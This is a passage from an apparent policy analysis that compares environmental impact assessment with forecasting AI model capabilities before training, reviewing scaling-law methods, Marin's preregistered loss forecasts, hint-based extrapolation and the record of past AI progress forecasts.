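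In his opinion, Justice Kavanaugh called for a "course correction of sorts", as the law firm Fredrikson reports. He described NEPA as a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", quoted in Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. He also recognized that a court doesn't always have to cancel an approval when the statement behind it is flawed. The permitting act that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, which Geman reported, goes further by letting a project proceed while the agency corrects a flawed review.

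### Other ways a prediction might help

A prediction that officials can lawfully ignore may still do some good. Culhane, in the Environment Canada volume, describes three accounts of how NEPA improved American decisions. In the scientific account, better predictions lead officials to better choices. In the second, the duty to write impact statements brings people who care about the environment into agencies that used to ignore it. In the third, outsiders can criticize an agency's plans once it has to publish them. Only the scientific account depends heavily on accurate predictions.

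Some evidence suggests that assessment changes institutions. Cashmore and colleagues cite a British count of about 175 Environment Agency staff working on assessments and 280 consultancies with expertise in them. These numbers show that people were considering environmental effects, but not that this improved projects.

The evidence on outsiders' influence is a little more direct. British research found that decision makers generally gave slightly more weight to consultation than to the assessment report. They listened most to major interest groups and local campaigners, and some distrusted the report because the developer had paid for it. Publishing the report also gave critics a chance to correct mistakes, but an agency could ignore the corrections, as the Army Corps of Engineers did when it denied an impact that a reviewer had correctly predicted.

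Thompson and Wetzel, two Montana state officials, give a much older example of officials setting a study aside in the same Environment Canada volume. In 1853 Congress told Secretary of War Jefferson Davis to survey routes for a railroad to the Pacific. Davis, a southerner who later led the Confederacy, recommended the southernmost route. After more than a decade of argument, the politicians chose a different route for their own reasons. The surveys omitted some of the railroad's worst effects, including the near-extinction of the bison. Thompson and Wetzel doubt that modern procedures have changed who decides or how. They think the main difference is that officials now have to explain their decisions in public.

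A statement can also contain promises to reduce harm, and outsiders can hold an agency to them. Culhane found that agencies mostly kept these promises. They averaged 3.28 on his four-rank scale, compared with 2.74 for ordinary impacts. The measures could still fail, as the liners at the American mines did.

Requiring developers to write capability forecasts might bring similar benefits even if the forecasts were poor. Staff would have to consider dangerous abilities before a training run, and developers might commit to safeguards they could otherwise put off. Outside criticism would help much less if the forecasts were confidential, since only the regulator could challenge them.

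### Duinker against Culhane

These accounts underlie the dispute between Culhane and Peter Duinker over vague predictions. Duinker prefers a wrong number to an untestable statement for two reasons. Officials already compare costs and revenues in dollars, so he expects them to give more attention to environmental effects that are also expressed in numbers. He also thinks people learn about a natural system mainly by finding out that they were wrong about it, which a vague prediction makes almost impossible.

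Duinker's example is logging in New Brunswick, Canada, where deer shelter in winter under mature spruce and fir. To protect them, the province required logging companies to keep 60 to 70 percent of each wintering area under cover and to cut no more than 10 hectares at a time. The companies could work out how much timber they lost to the rules. But nobody had forecast how many deer there would be with or without the rules, so nobody knew whether the deer benefited. Duinker wanted the province to forecast deer numbers under different logging plans and then count the deer. He even hoped for large errors, because they would force the forecasters to rethink their model, whereas a correct forecast might only be lucky.

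A compute threshold resembles the rule on tree cover because in both cases lawmakers limit something they can measure in the hope of controlling something else. They can't tell how well a compute threshold works unless somebody also measures the capabilities of models above and below it.

Culhane replies that Congress didn't create NEPA so that "number-crunching evaluators could test nice data". He calls the forecast about the school in St. Paul maddening to audit but perfectly sensible. He thinks the scrutiny NEPA brought had little to do with how many numbers agencies published. He accepts that a forecast without numbers is useless for calculating which option is best, but says the same of a forecast with wrong numbers.

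Neither had much evidence about how officials respond. Almost 20 years later, Cashmore and colleagues found no detailed research on how the form of a prediction affects the people who use it. They suggest that a timely comparison of several designs might do more good than a precise forecast for the developer's preferred design.

The Tarifa surveys partly support both men. Because the observers had recorded numbers, Ferrer and colleagues could show that the method was failing and recommend a better one, with separate predictions for each species and each turbine. But by then officials had already used those numbers to approve 20 sites and refuse 33. Several countries had licensed wind farms using similar surveys, yet the researchers found no earlier study comparing the predicted risk with actual deaths. Wrong predictions can be useful in the way Duinker hoped only if someone checks them in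 time to change the next decision.

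## How a capability forecast is made before training

The assessors at Tarifa assumed that bird deaths would rise with the number of birds, and they had no cheap way to test this before companies built the turbines. AI developers can test their assumptions more easily by training dozens of small models for a fraction of the cost of a large one, fitting a formula to the results of the smallest, and checking whether it predicts the results of the rest.

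Developers usually predict a large model's loss from the losses of smaller models, then convert the predicted loss into a score on a particular test.

### From small models to a predicted loss

The small models form a ladder. They share a design, a data mixture and a set of rules for choosing training settings, and differ mainly in how much compute was used to train them. One of the best-documented ladders is Delphi, built by Marin, a project that publishes its code, data and training logs. Delphi's compute budgets run from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, according to a model card, Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. The same compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot, so Marin trained several models at each of the smaller budgets to find which combination gives the lowest loss.

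A model's loss depends on the probability it gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8 percent, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15 percent. Developers commonly fit the losses with this scaling law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

- *L(C)* is the predicted loss of a model trained with compute *C*, in FLOP.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
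- *A* sets how far above *E* the small models start.
- *α* (alpha) sets how quickly extra compute closes the gap.

Suppose, in an invented example, that *E* is 1.7, and that the developer's models have a loss of 2.5 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 2.1 at 10²². The gap above *E* has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4, so a hundredfold increase in compute halves it. That makes *α* about 0.15 and *A* about 819. Another hundredfold increase should halve the gap again, to 0.2:

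L(10²⁴) = 1.7 + 0.2 = 1.9

The example takes *E* as known, but a developer has to estimate it, and two models aren't enough. A curve through the same two points would give a loss of 1.88 at 10²⁴ if *E* were 1.6, and 1.93 if it were 1.8. More models narrow the range, but the small ones provide little information about *E* because their losses are still far above it.

### From loss to a test score

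Scores on a test usually follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls. They stay near zero (or near the score for guessing) while the model is too weak for the test, climb steeply as it begins to solve problems, and level off near the top. For the invented model, suppose the curve is:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(10(L − 2.0)))

The score is 50 percent at a loss of 2.0, and the 10 sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls. The predicted loss of 1.9 gives a forecast score of 73 percent. If the true loss is 1.95, the score is only 62 percent, so an error of less than 3 percent in the loss forecast makes the capability forecast 11 points too high. If the true loss is 1.85, the score is 82 percent and the capability forecast is 9 points too low.

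The same error would matter little on a flat part of the curve. At a loss of 2.5 the model scores 0.7 percent, and an error of 0.05 in either direction would put the score between 0.4 and 1.1 percent. So a developer may predict some test scores closely and others poorly from the same loss forecast. The least certain predictions will be for abilities the new model is just acquiring, which are also the abilities that a rule with a capability threshold is most likely to cover.

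The uncertainty over *E* also affects the forecast. The three values above, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8, give forecasts of 77, 73 and 67 percent, even though all three curves pass exactly through the developer's two results.

### Forecasts that Marin registered in advance

Researchers usually test forecasting methods in hindsight. They take an existing large model, hide its result, and try to predict it from smaller models. This is informative, but someone who knows the result can keep adjusting the method until the prediction matches. Marin has published some forecasts before the result was known, which removes that possibility.

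The largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and was trained with 10²³ FLOP. According to the Marin Community card, the registered forecast came within 0.2 percent of the model's final loss. The forecast was based on models that used 300 times less compute. In the invented example, a 0.2 percent error in the loss would change the score by less than one point.

The accuracy of a forecast depends heavily on the fitting method. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts for seven larger Delphi runs, from 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP. The Marin team's own forecast missed by 0.018 on average, while a standard formula fitted to 81 smaller runs missed by 0.149, about eight times as much. On the invented S-curve, if the forecast were 73 percent, a miss of 0.149 would mean an actual score of 38 or 92 percent, depending on the direction of the miss. The paper's own method, which uses a machine-learning model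 to correct the standard formula, missed by only 0.009 on average but by 0.032 on the largest run. However, this method was designed after the Delphi results were public.

Marin then tried a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. According to Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before launching a 10²³ FLOP run with 129 billion parameters, and the actual loss was lower. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts the result within 1 percent of the prediction. The team was pleased, since a lower loss means a better model, but for a regulator this would be a small under-forecast of capability. In the invented example, 1 percent of the loss corresponds to about 4 points.

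The project's biggest run so far trains a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them in use at a time, on 18 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the run takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The prediction was public by September 2, about two weeks into the run, when Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced it. The next day Hall wrote that the run was going "almost boringly well" and matching the team's predictions.

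Pretraining finished on November 5. A loss chart in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) shows that the team updated the data mixture and twice increased the model's context length during the run. To judge the forecast fairly, an auditor would need to know which of these changes it had allowed for.

All three registered forecasts were of loss. The Delphi team also forecast scores on tests of general knowledge, programming and mathematics, which is harder.

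### Why near-zero scores hide what is coming

A developer needs to know the S-curve to convert loss into a score, but can often learn almost nothing about it from small models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, every Delphi model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5 and 2 percent, while the 10²³ FLOP model scored 25.9 percent.

The invented example shows why scores near zero are a poor basis for a forecast. Suppose the developer has trained nothing above 10²⁰ FLOP, where the loss is 2.5 and the score is 0.7 percent. The curve used above fits that result, but so does one that is half as steep and reaches 50 percent only at a loss of 1.5. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two curves give scores of 0.02 and 0.13 percent, a difference of about one problem in a thousand, which is too small to distinguish from noise. The developer could therefore defend either curve, but at the predicted loss of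 1.9 the original gives 73 percent and the other gives 12 percent.

Errors of this kind can be large, in either direction. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the scores of the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The curve predicted a score close to 100 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12 percent. On the Delphi ladder, a standard fit to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP predicted a GSM8K score for the 10²³ FLOP model that was 13 points too low, about half the true score. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

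The Delphi team got around this problem by measuring the probability a model gives the right answer, which improves before the score does. On a multiple-choice question, a small model may still choose the wrong answer even as the probability it gives the right one slowly rises. The team extrapolated these probabilities along the ladder, then converted them to scores with an S-curve fitted to other developers' models, some of which scored well enough to supply the part of the curve the small models couldn't. This works only if probability and score are related in the same way for the new model as for those models. A developer at the frontier may have no better models to fit the curve to.

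Another option is to give small models many attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will usually appear unable to solve it if tested once, but has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts. More attempts take more compute, though, so this method can become impractical for the hardest problems.

### Fitting scores directly to compute

Some researchers skip the loss and fit test scores to training compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters and proposed this formula:

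−log(Q) = A / C^α

Here *Q* is the share of questions the model gets right, *C* is training compute, and *A* and *α* are fitted separately for each test and are not the same numbers as in the loss formula. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale the score so that random guessing scores zero. They also discard models that score less than 5 points above guessing, because those results are too noisy to help.

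The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points across 12 tests, ranging from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. A regulator who relied on the average would therefore have chosen too small a margin for mathematics.

Krajewski and colleagues also ran the two-stage method on the same models. The direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, and the two-stage versions missed by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-stage curves sometimes fitted the small models better but still predicted the large ones worse. They attribute this to compounding errors, as in the invented example, where a small mistake about loss became a larger one about the score. A close fit to a developer's small models is therefore weak evidence that the forecast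 is good.

The direct formula holds only for a given mixture of training data. When the team trained models on ordinary web text, the models still improved predictably on general questions but did no better than chance at programming and mathematics. A developer that added biology papers to its data after making a forecast would need a new one.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, asked how far such formulas reach. They studied pass rates, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts:

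−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

All three constants depend on *k*. *E₀* accounts for problems the model would keep failing no matter how much compute went into it, and falls to about zero by 100 attempts. OpenAI had used a related formula to forecast GPT-4's programming score.

The test used eight open Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 GSM8K problems. The researchers hid the model trained with the most compute, 2.16 × 10²² FLOP, and predicted its pass rate from the smaller models, adding larger ones step by step. For one or 100 attempts per problem, the forecasts became reliable once the reference models included one trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, they needed one with about a thirtieth. Even then, the typical error for one attempt was about 10 percent of the logarithm of the pass rate, so a model with a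 true pass rate of 20 percent might get a forecast of 17 or 23 percent.

A related formula predicts pass rates from the probability a model gives to a correct written solution. Its constants stayed stable when the researchers fitted them to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. However, its predictions for the target were no more accurate overall, and a developer would still have to forecast that probability for a model it hadn't trained.

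### Forecasting from the first part of a run

Average loss discards a lot of information. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is better at ordinary prose and the other at algebra. Two methods from 2026 are designed to recover that information, but their published forecasts begin after training has started.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the formula with a small neural network. They trained it on the histories of 144 training runs to predict how scores develop on 66 tests. Given the first 20 percent of a new run, the network forecast the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves. It did better even though the researchers gave the S-curves the true future loss. The S-curves' error was about four times as high on unfamiliar families of models as on familiar ones.

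The network also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80 percent ranges contained the true score 77.6 percent of the time, close to the intended rate. Few forecasting studies report such ranges, and Krajewski and colleagues list their absence as a limitation of their own work. A regulator setting a safety margin needs such a range more than slightly better average accuracy.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) computes 80 proxy metrics from a model's word-by-word predictions on solutions written by experts. The metrics include how highly the model ranked the expert's next word and how uncertain its prediction was. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the correct next step highly.

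These metrics ranked 18 models by reasoning ability much more accurately than loss did. Their rank correlation with the models' test results (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship) was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. In a separate test, the researchers used early checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) to forecast scores after 18 times as much training. These forecasts had roughly half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute.

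Neither method, as tested, could satisfy a rule that requires a forecast before the run begins, but both would suit a regulator who wanted an updated forecast by the time a run was a fifth complete.

### Giving small models hints

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues get useful scores from models that would otherwise score near zero by adding hints to the test. In one version, the model sees the first part of a worked solution, with the final answer removed. In another, it sees the whole solution with some of the words blanked out. As the hints get stronger, scores rise smoothly, even for models that solve almost nothing unaided.

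The weakest Delphi models, those trained with less than 10²² FLOP, scored at most 12 percent on GSM8K even when given the entire solution. The researchers therefore paired them with a stronger "teacher", a Llama model from Meta with the solution in its prompt. A language model assigns a number to every possible next token before choosing one. The researchers multiplied the teacher's numbers by a hint level *H* and added them to the small model's. At *H* = 0 the teacher contributes nothing, and at high levels its numbers in effect determine the answer.

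They then fitted one formula to all the models and hint levels together:

score = max(F, B + (T − B)·σ(β₁·log₁₀C + β₂·H + β₃))

- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the S-curve.
- *T* is the ceiling that scores approach.
- *B* is the bottom of the S-curve, and *F* is a floor for models too weak to have left the noise.
- *β₁* and *β₂* are the effects of compute and hints, and *β₃* shifts the whole curve.

The formula adds the effects of compute and hints, so a given increase in one always has the same effect as a fixed increase in the other. For example, one unit of hint might help a small model as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. The researchers can therefore measure how small models' performance rises along the S-curve with hints, and infer how a large model will perform without them. To forecast the large model's performance, they enter its compute and set *H* to zero.

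The formula used Delphi models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the 10²³ model's GSM8K score to within 3 points. This thousandfold extrapolation is well beyond the hundredfold limit Schaeffer and colleagues found for ordinary pass-rate formulas. Across reference ladders of nine different heights, the average error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6.

These results needed more small runs than Marin had originally trained. Two runs with identical settings end up slightly different because each starts from different random numbers, so the researchers trained extra copies at the smaller budgets and averaged them. With only the original copy at each budget, the average error was 10.2 points, so a developer that saved money on repeat runs could lose most of the benefit.

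All nine forecasts concern one finished model on one test, and the researchers could check against that model's score while they developed the method. Results for other families provide some wider support. Hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across pretrained and post-trained models on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test covering many subjects. But only one of the five families, Delphi, was built as a ladder. The others are ordinary product lines, whose members may differ in more than size.

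| Method | What it forecasts from | Distance to the target | Reported error | Usable before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss formula (Marin Community) | Small models | 300× the compute | 0.2% of the loss | Yes; registered in advance |
| Direct fit (Krajewski and colleagues) | Small models | Up to 6.7× | 2.0 points on average; 5.6 on GSM8K | Yes |
| Pass-rate formula (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Small models | Reliable to about 100× | About 10% of the log pass rate | Yes |
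| Learned extrapolation (Hu and colleagues) | First 20% of the same run | Up to 5× | 1.99 points on average | No |
| Proxy metrics (Patel and colleagues) | Early part of the same run | 18× | About half that of loss or compute | Not as tested |
| Hints with a teacher (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Small models | 1,000× | Under 3 points on GSM8K | Yes |

### Known benchmarks, base models and modest scale

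The researchers measured the errors in the table under favorable conditions, mostly using well-known benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions, clear right answers and, often, published solutions. A regulator would care more about tests of hacking or weapons development, which can have few tasks and cost a lot to run. Van Adrichem and colleagues put one attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack at $3,000 to $5,000. They think hints could work there, with the evaluator replaying part of a successful attack and the model finishing it, but they haven't tried hints on safety tests. Hints and proxy metrics also require somebody to write out correct solutions, and for a test of weapons design those solutions would be dangerous.

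Some ordinary benchmarks are also hard to predict. Patel and colleagues cite earlier research in which only a minority of scaling laws for individual tests extrapolated reliably. Some scores level off early, and a few get worse as models grow. Krajewski and colleagues expect sudden jumps to be more likely on tests that combine several skills or count only complete success. For example, if a hacking exercise requires ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes it in about 11 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step, the model completes it in about 60 percent.

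Most of the models were base models, which had no post-training. Post-training can change scores in ways that a formula fitted to base models doesn't account for.

The models were also small compared with the thresholds in rules that might use such forecasts. When researchers forecast scores from training compute, the largest target model had used 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the European threshold and a thousandth of the American ones. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model is much bigger, but at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP it is still below the thresholds in both places. If the hundredfold limit on pass-rate formulas also holds at the frontier, a developer planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need a reference model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only 1 percent of the main run's compute, but ten times the compute used for the largest model in the Delphi ladder.

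## How capability forecasts compared with the finished models

A team that trains a series of small models to forecast a larger one controls nearly everything that could make the forecast wrong. Commercial developers, however, change their data and methods between models, and outsiders often don't know how much compute a model used. Forecasts made under those conditions have been both too high and too low, sometimes by a lot.

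A rule that applies before training needs a forecast of one particular model, but most forecasts graded so far predict the best score any model will reach by a certain date. Those forecasters have to guess how much companies will spend and what they will invent, which a developer planning a run largely knows already. The best score also hides failures, because a rival's model may reach the predicted score when one company's model disappoints. A good record at forecasting the best score therefore doesn't show that anyone can forecast a particular run.

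### Two forecasts of GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes OpenAI's forecasts for its own frontier model. The company fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code. It called the prediction highly accurate but gave no figure for the error. It also predicted pass rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. These predictions were close for five of the six groups into which OpenAI sorted the problems by difficulty, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

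OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the six groups because small models' pass rates on them are too close to zero to measure. A regulator would care most about problems like these, because a model that solves them has an ability its predecessors lacked.

OpenAI's predictions would also have come too late for a licensing authority. The company made the loss prediction shortly after the run began and registered the HumanEval predictions before training ended, although it says it used no results from the run.

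Hindsight Neglect, a benchmark in the same report, tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone who had extrapolated it would have under-forecast GPT-4's score. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. Marin has since publicly registered forecasts, mainly of loss, for training runs using up to about a ninth of the compute that outsiders estimate was used for GPT-4.

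*Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions* evaluates an outsider's forecast from February 2023. GPT-4 had finished training the previous August, but OpenAI hadn't released it, so the forecaster worked from published scaling laws and older models. The forecast was 79.4 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. The forecast was probably too low partly because the forecaster assumed about a quarter of the compute that a later estimate gives for GPT-4. A developer would know how much compute its own run used.

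The forecast score of 79.4 percent was 8 percent below GPT-4's actual score of 86.4 percent, which the forecaster considered fairly accurate. A reader replied that the forecast implied wrong answers on 20.6 percent of the questions, while GPT-4 got 13.6 percent wrong, so the forecast overstated its error rate by about half. Comparing error rates is more useful for safety when scores are high, because a long attack may fail at a single wrong step.

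### How many tests follow a trend

Developers can choose to publish forecasts only for tests with predictable scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models' scores with their loss on all 46 tests from an earlier study. On 18 tests, or 39 percent, a simple transformation made the relationship a straight line, which someone could extend to larger models. On the other 28, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered too widely, or showed no trend.

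On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The second study found no trend on BoolQ, a reading test, because its models were too similar in loss.

Lourie and colleagues counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, although several forecasting methods are designed to fit an S-curve, so the 39 percent does not measure how many forecasts came true. They also relied on existing models, and those in the second study had at most a billion parameters. They recommend that investigators verify a scaling law in their own setting before relying on it. A regulator could require developers to do this for each dangerous capability they forecast.

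More recent work hasn't solved the problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls the results of downstream scaling laws mixed. It also cites evidence that loss corresponds closely to capability across model sizes and designs if the pre-training data stay the same.

### What forecasters expected of the whole field

In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted how well the best AI agents would do by January 2026 in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They fitted a straight line between models' release dates and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and then an S-curve from those ratings to scores on three tests. When they tried the method on past data, its typical error was 9.5 points, compared with 19.7 when they used training compute instead of the release date. Release dates reflect better algorithms as well as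 larger training runs, but the method gives the same forecast for any two models released on the same day.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores reached by the end of 2025, which allow a comparison:

- On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems, the forecast was 87 percent and the best score was 80.9 percent.
- On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, the forecast was 66 percent and the best score was 82 percent.
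- On RE-Bench, which tests open-ended machine learning research and sets human experts' performance at 1, the forecast was 0.73 and the best score was 1.13.

Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95 percent range from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents reached that level about a year before the central date. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low because it relied on scores from tests with little elicitation.

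Epoch AI also grades a survey that asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast scores on five tests. The median forecast was nearly exact for RE-Bench and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It was 7 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified, 13 too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and 20 too low on Cybench, which tests hacking. Respondents expected the best Cybench score to rise by 27 points during the year, and it rose by 47. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls the survey about right on benchmarks overall. That is fair on average, but the Cybench forecast would have badly misled a regulator worried about hacking.

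AI Futures Project itself overestimated the pace of progress in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI development that it published in April 2025. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had the best model scoring 85 percent on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 percent. The 65 percent estimate depends on how the group averaged its results. A simple mean across the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, though seven of them were about compute, which therefore makes up nearly half of that mean.

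By November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. This part of the scenario, which had been judged too fast within the previous year, was now judged too slow.

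In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI progress since 2020, reviewed ten forecasts for the end of that year (Planned Obsolescence (2026)). In each of five areas, Cotra had named one task that AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing by then and a harder one with about a 20 percent chance. Models had already beaten a Pokémon game and achieved a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, video and logistics were roughly on track, and nobody had seen an AI organize a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than expected. The speedup may not extend to messier work, because Cotra had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

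Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would match humans shows how one wrong assumption can spoil a long-range forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, it was close on how much companies would spend and on the price of compute, but far too low on how quickly algorithms would improve. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the difference compounds to:

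(10.7 ÷ 3.6)⁵ ≈ 230

A forecast based on those growth rates would have underestimated effective compute by a factor of about 230 after five years. Such errors have much less time to grow when the forecast is made a few months before a training run.

Expert panels have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, about a range of risks and technologies. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on three AI tests and the question of whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. The same people expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did and carbon capture to grow faster,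 so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

The institute's newer panel, which met in April and May 2026, made a similar mistake. It forecast the longest software task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that models would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on May 8, before it closed, METR reported a model that could manage 3 hours and 6 minutes.

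*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts from several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. AI company leaders' forecasts were mostly a little too high. Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026, made in March 2025, were too low.

### What a forecast based on pre-training leaves out

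Most methods that forecast from small models predict capabilities only up to the end of pre-training. This mattered less in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after post-training. Developers have since gained much more capability from post-training.

AI Futures Project thinks GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably made by further training the same pre-trained model in different ways. Outsiders generally guess the same, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. If so, a forecast written before that model's pre-training would have needed to anticipate several later products. The group's best guess in early 2026, with very wide uncertainty, was that no leading company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. Yet the best Cybench score more than doubled during 2025. If the guess is right,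 larger pre-training runs probably don't explain most of that improvement.

How much post-training adds depends on the task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used several thousand models to estimate a ceiling for each amount of pre-training compute, defined as the score that only 2 percent of post-trained models would exceed. Pre-trained models were close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge, but well below it on hard mathematics and on following instructions. On four of six tests, ceilings fitted to earlier models held for later ones, with the share of models above the ceiling within 2 percentage points of the intended 2 percent, but in mathematics the ceiling kept rising.

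For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on hard mathematics rose from 3 percent in 2022, when the data begin, to 94 percent by 2026. Post-training can't explain all of this rise, because the comparison holds model size constant but not compute, and developers can train a model of a given size on more text. When Zhang and colleagues held compute constant, they found that the mathematics ceiling had risen mainly for models with the most compute, the ones that regulation covers. They tested the ceilings only within the range of compute they had already seen, so the results don't show what a training run with more compute than any before it would produce.

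A regulator that knew little about a model beyond its compute could badly misjudge its capability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They ranked the models by how much performance each got from its compute, after allowing for the developer and the release period. A model at the 10th percentile of this ranking would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th.

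Their results allow a rough conversion into scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A 41-fold advantage is therefore worth:

0.79 × log₁₀(41) ≈ 1.27

If the less efficient model scores 35 percent, the more efficient one scores about 66 percent with the same compute. On hard mathematics, the efficiency gap was 186-fold. A developer should be able to forecast its own model more accurately than this spread implies, because it knows its data and methods and because the spread includes many small or specialized models. Among the top models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute, but their data end in March 2025, and they counted only the compute used in the main training run.

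Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that gains from sources other than pre-training undermine most frontier AI rules, which assume that larger pre-training runs are the main source of new capabilities. Caputo cited reports that the latest large runs had disappointed their developers, who were turning to models that reason at length before answering. The European threshold counts the compute used to train a model, so it doesn't obviously cover the compute used each time someone runs it. Todd wrote in October 2026 that pre-training had continued to deliver gains, alongside reinforcement learning, reasoning at the time of use, and better software around the model. Caputo's objection still holds, because even while pre-training keeps improving, a rule can miss a dangerous model if the other sources add enough capability.

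The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and it solved about 33 percent of SWE-Bench Verified. The best public system using the same model had prompts written for the test and used more computation per problem, and it solved 62.2 percent. That 29-point gap is larger than any error in the team's percentage forecasts for January 2026. The team therefore published two forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified, 54 percent with little elicitation and 87 percent with a lot.

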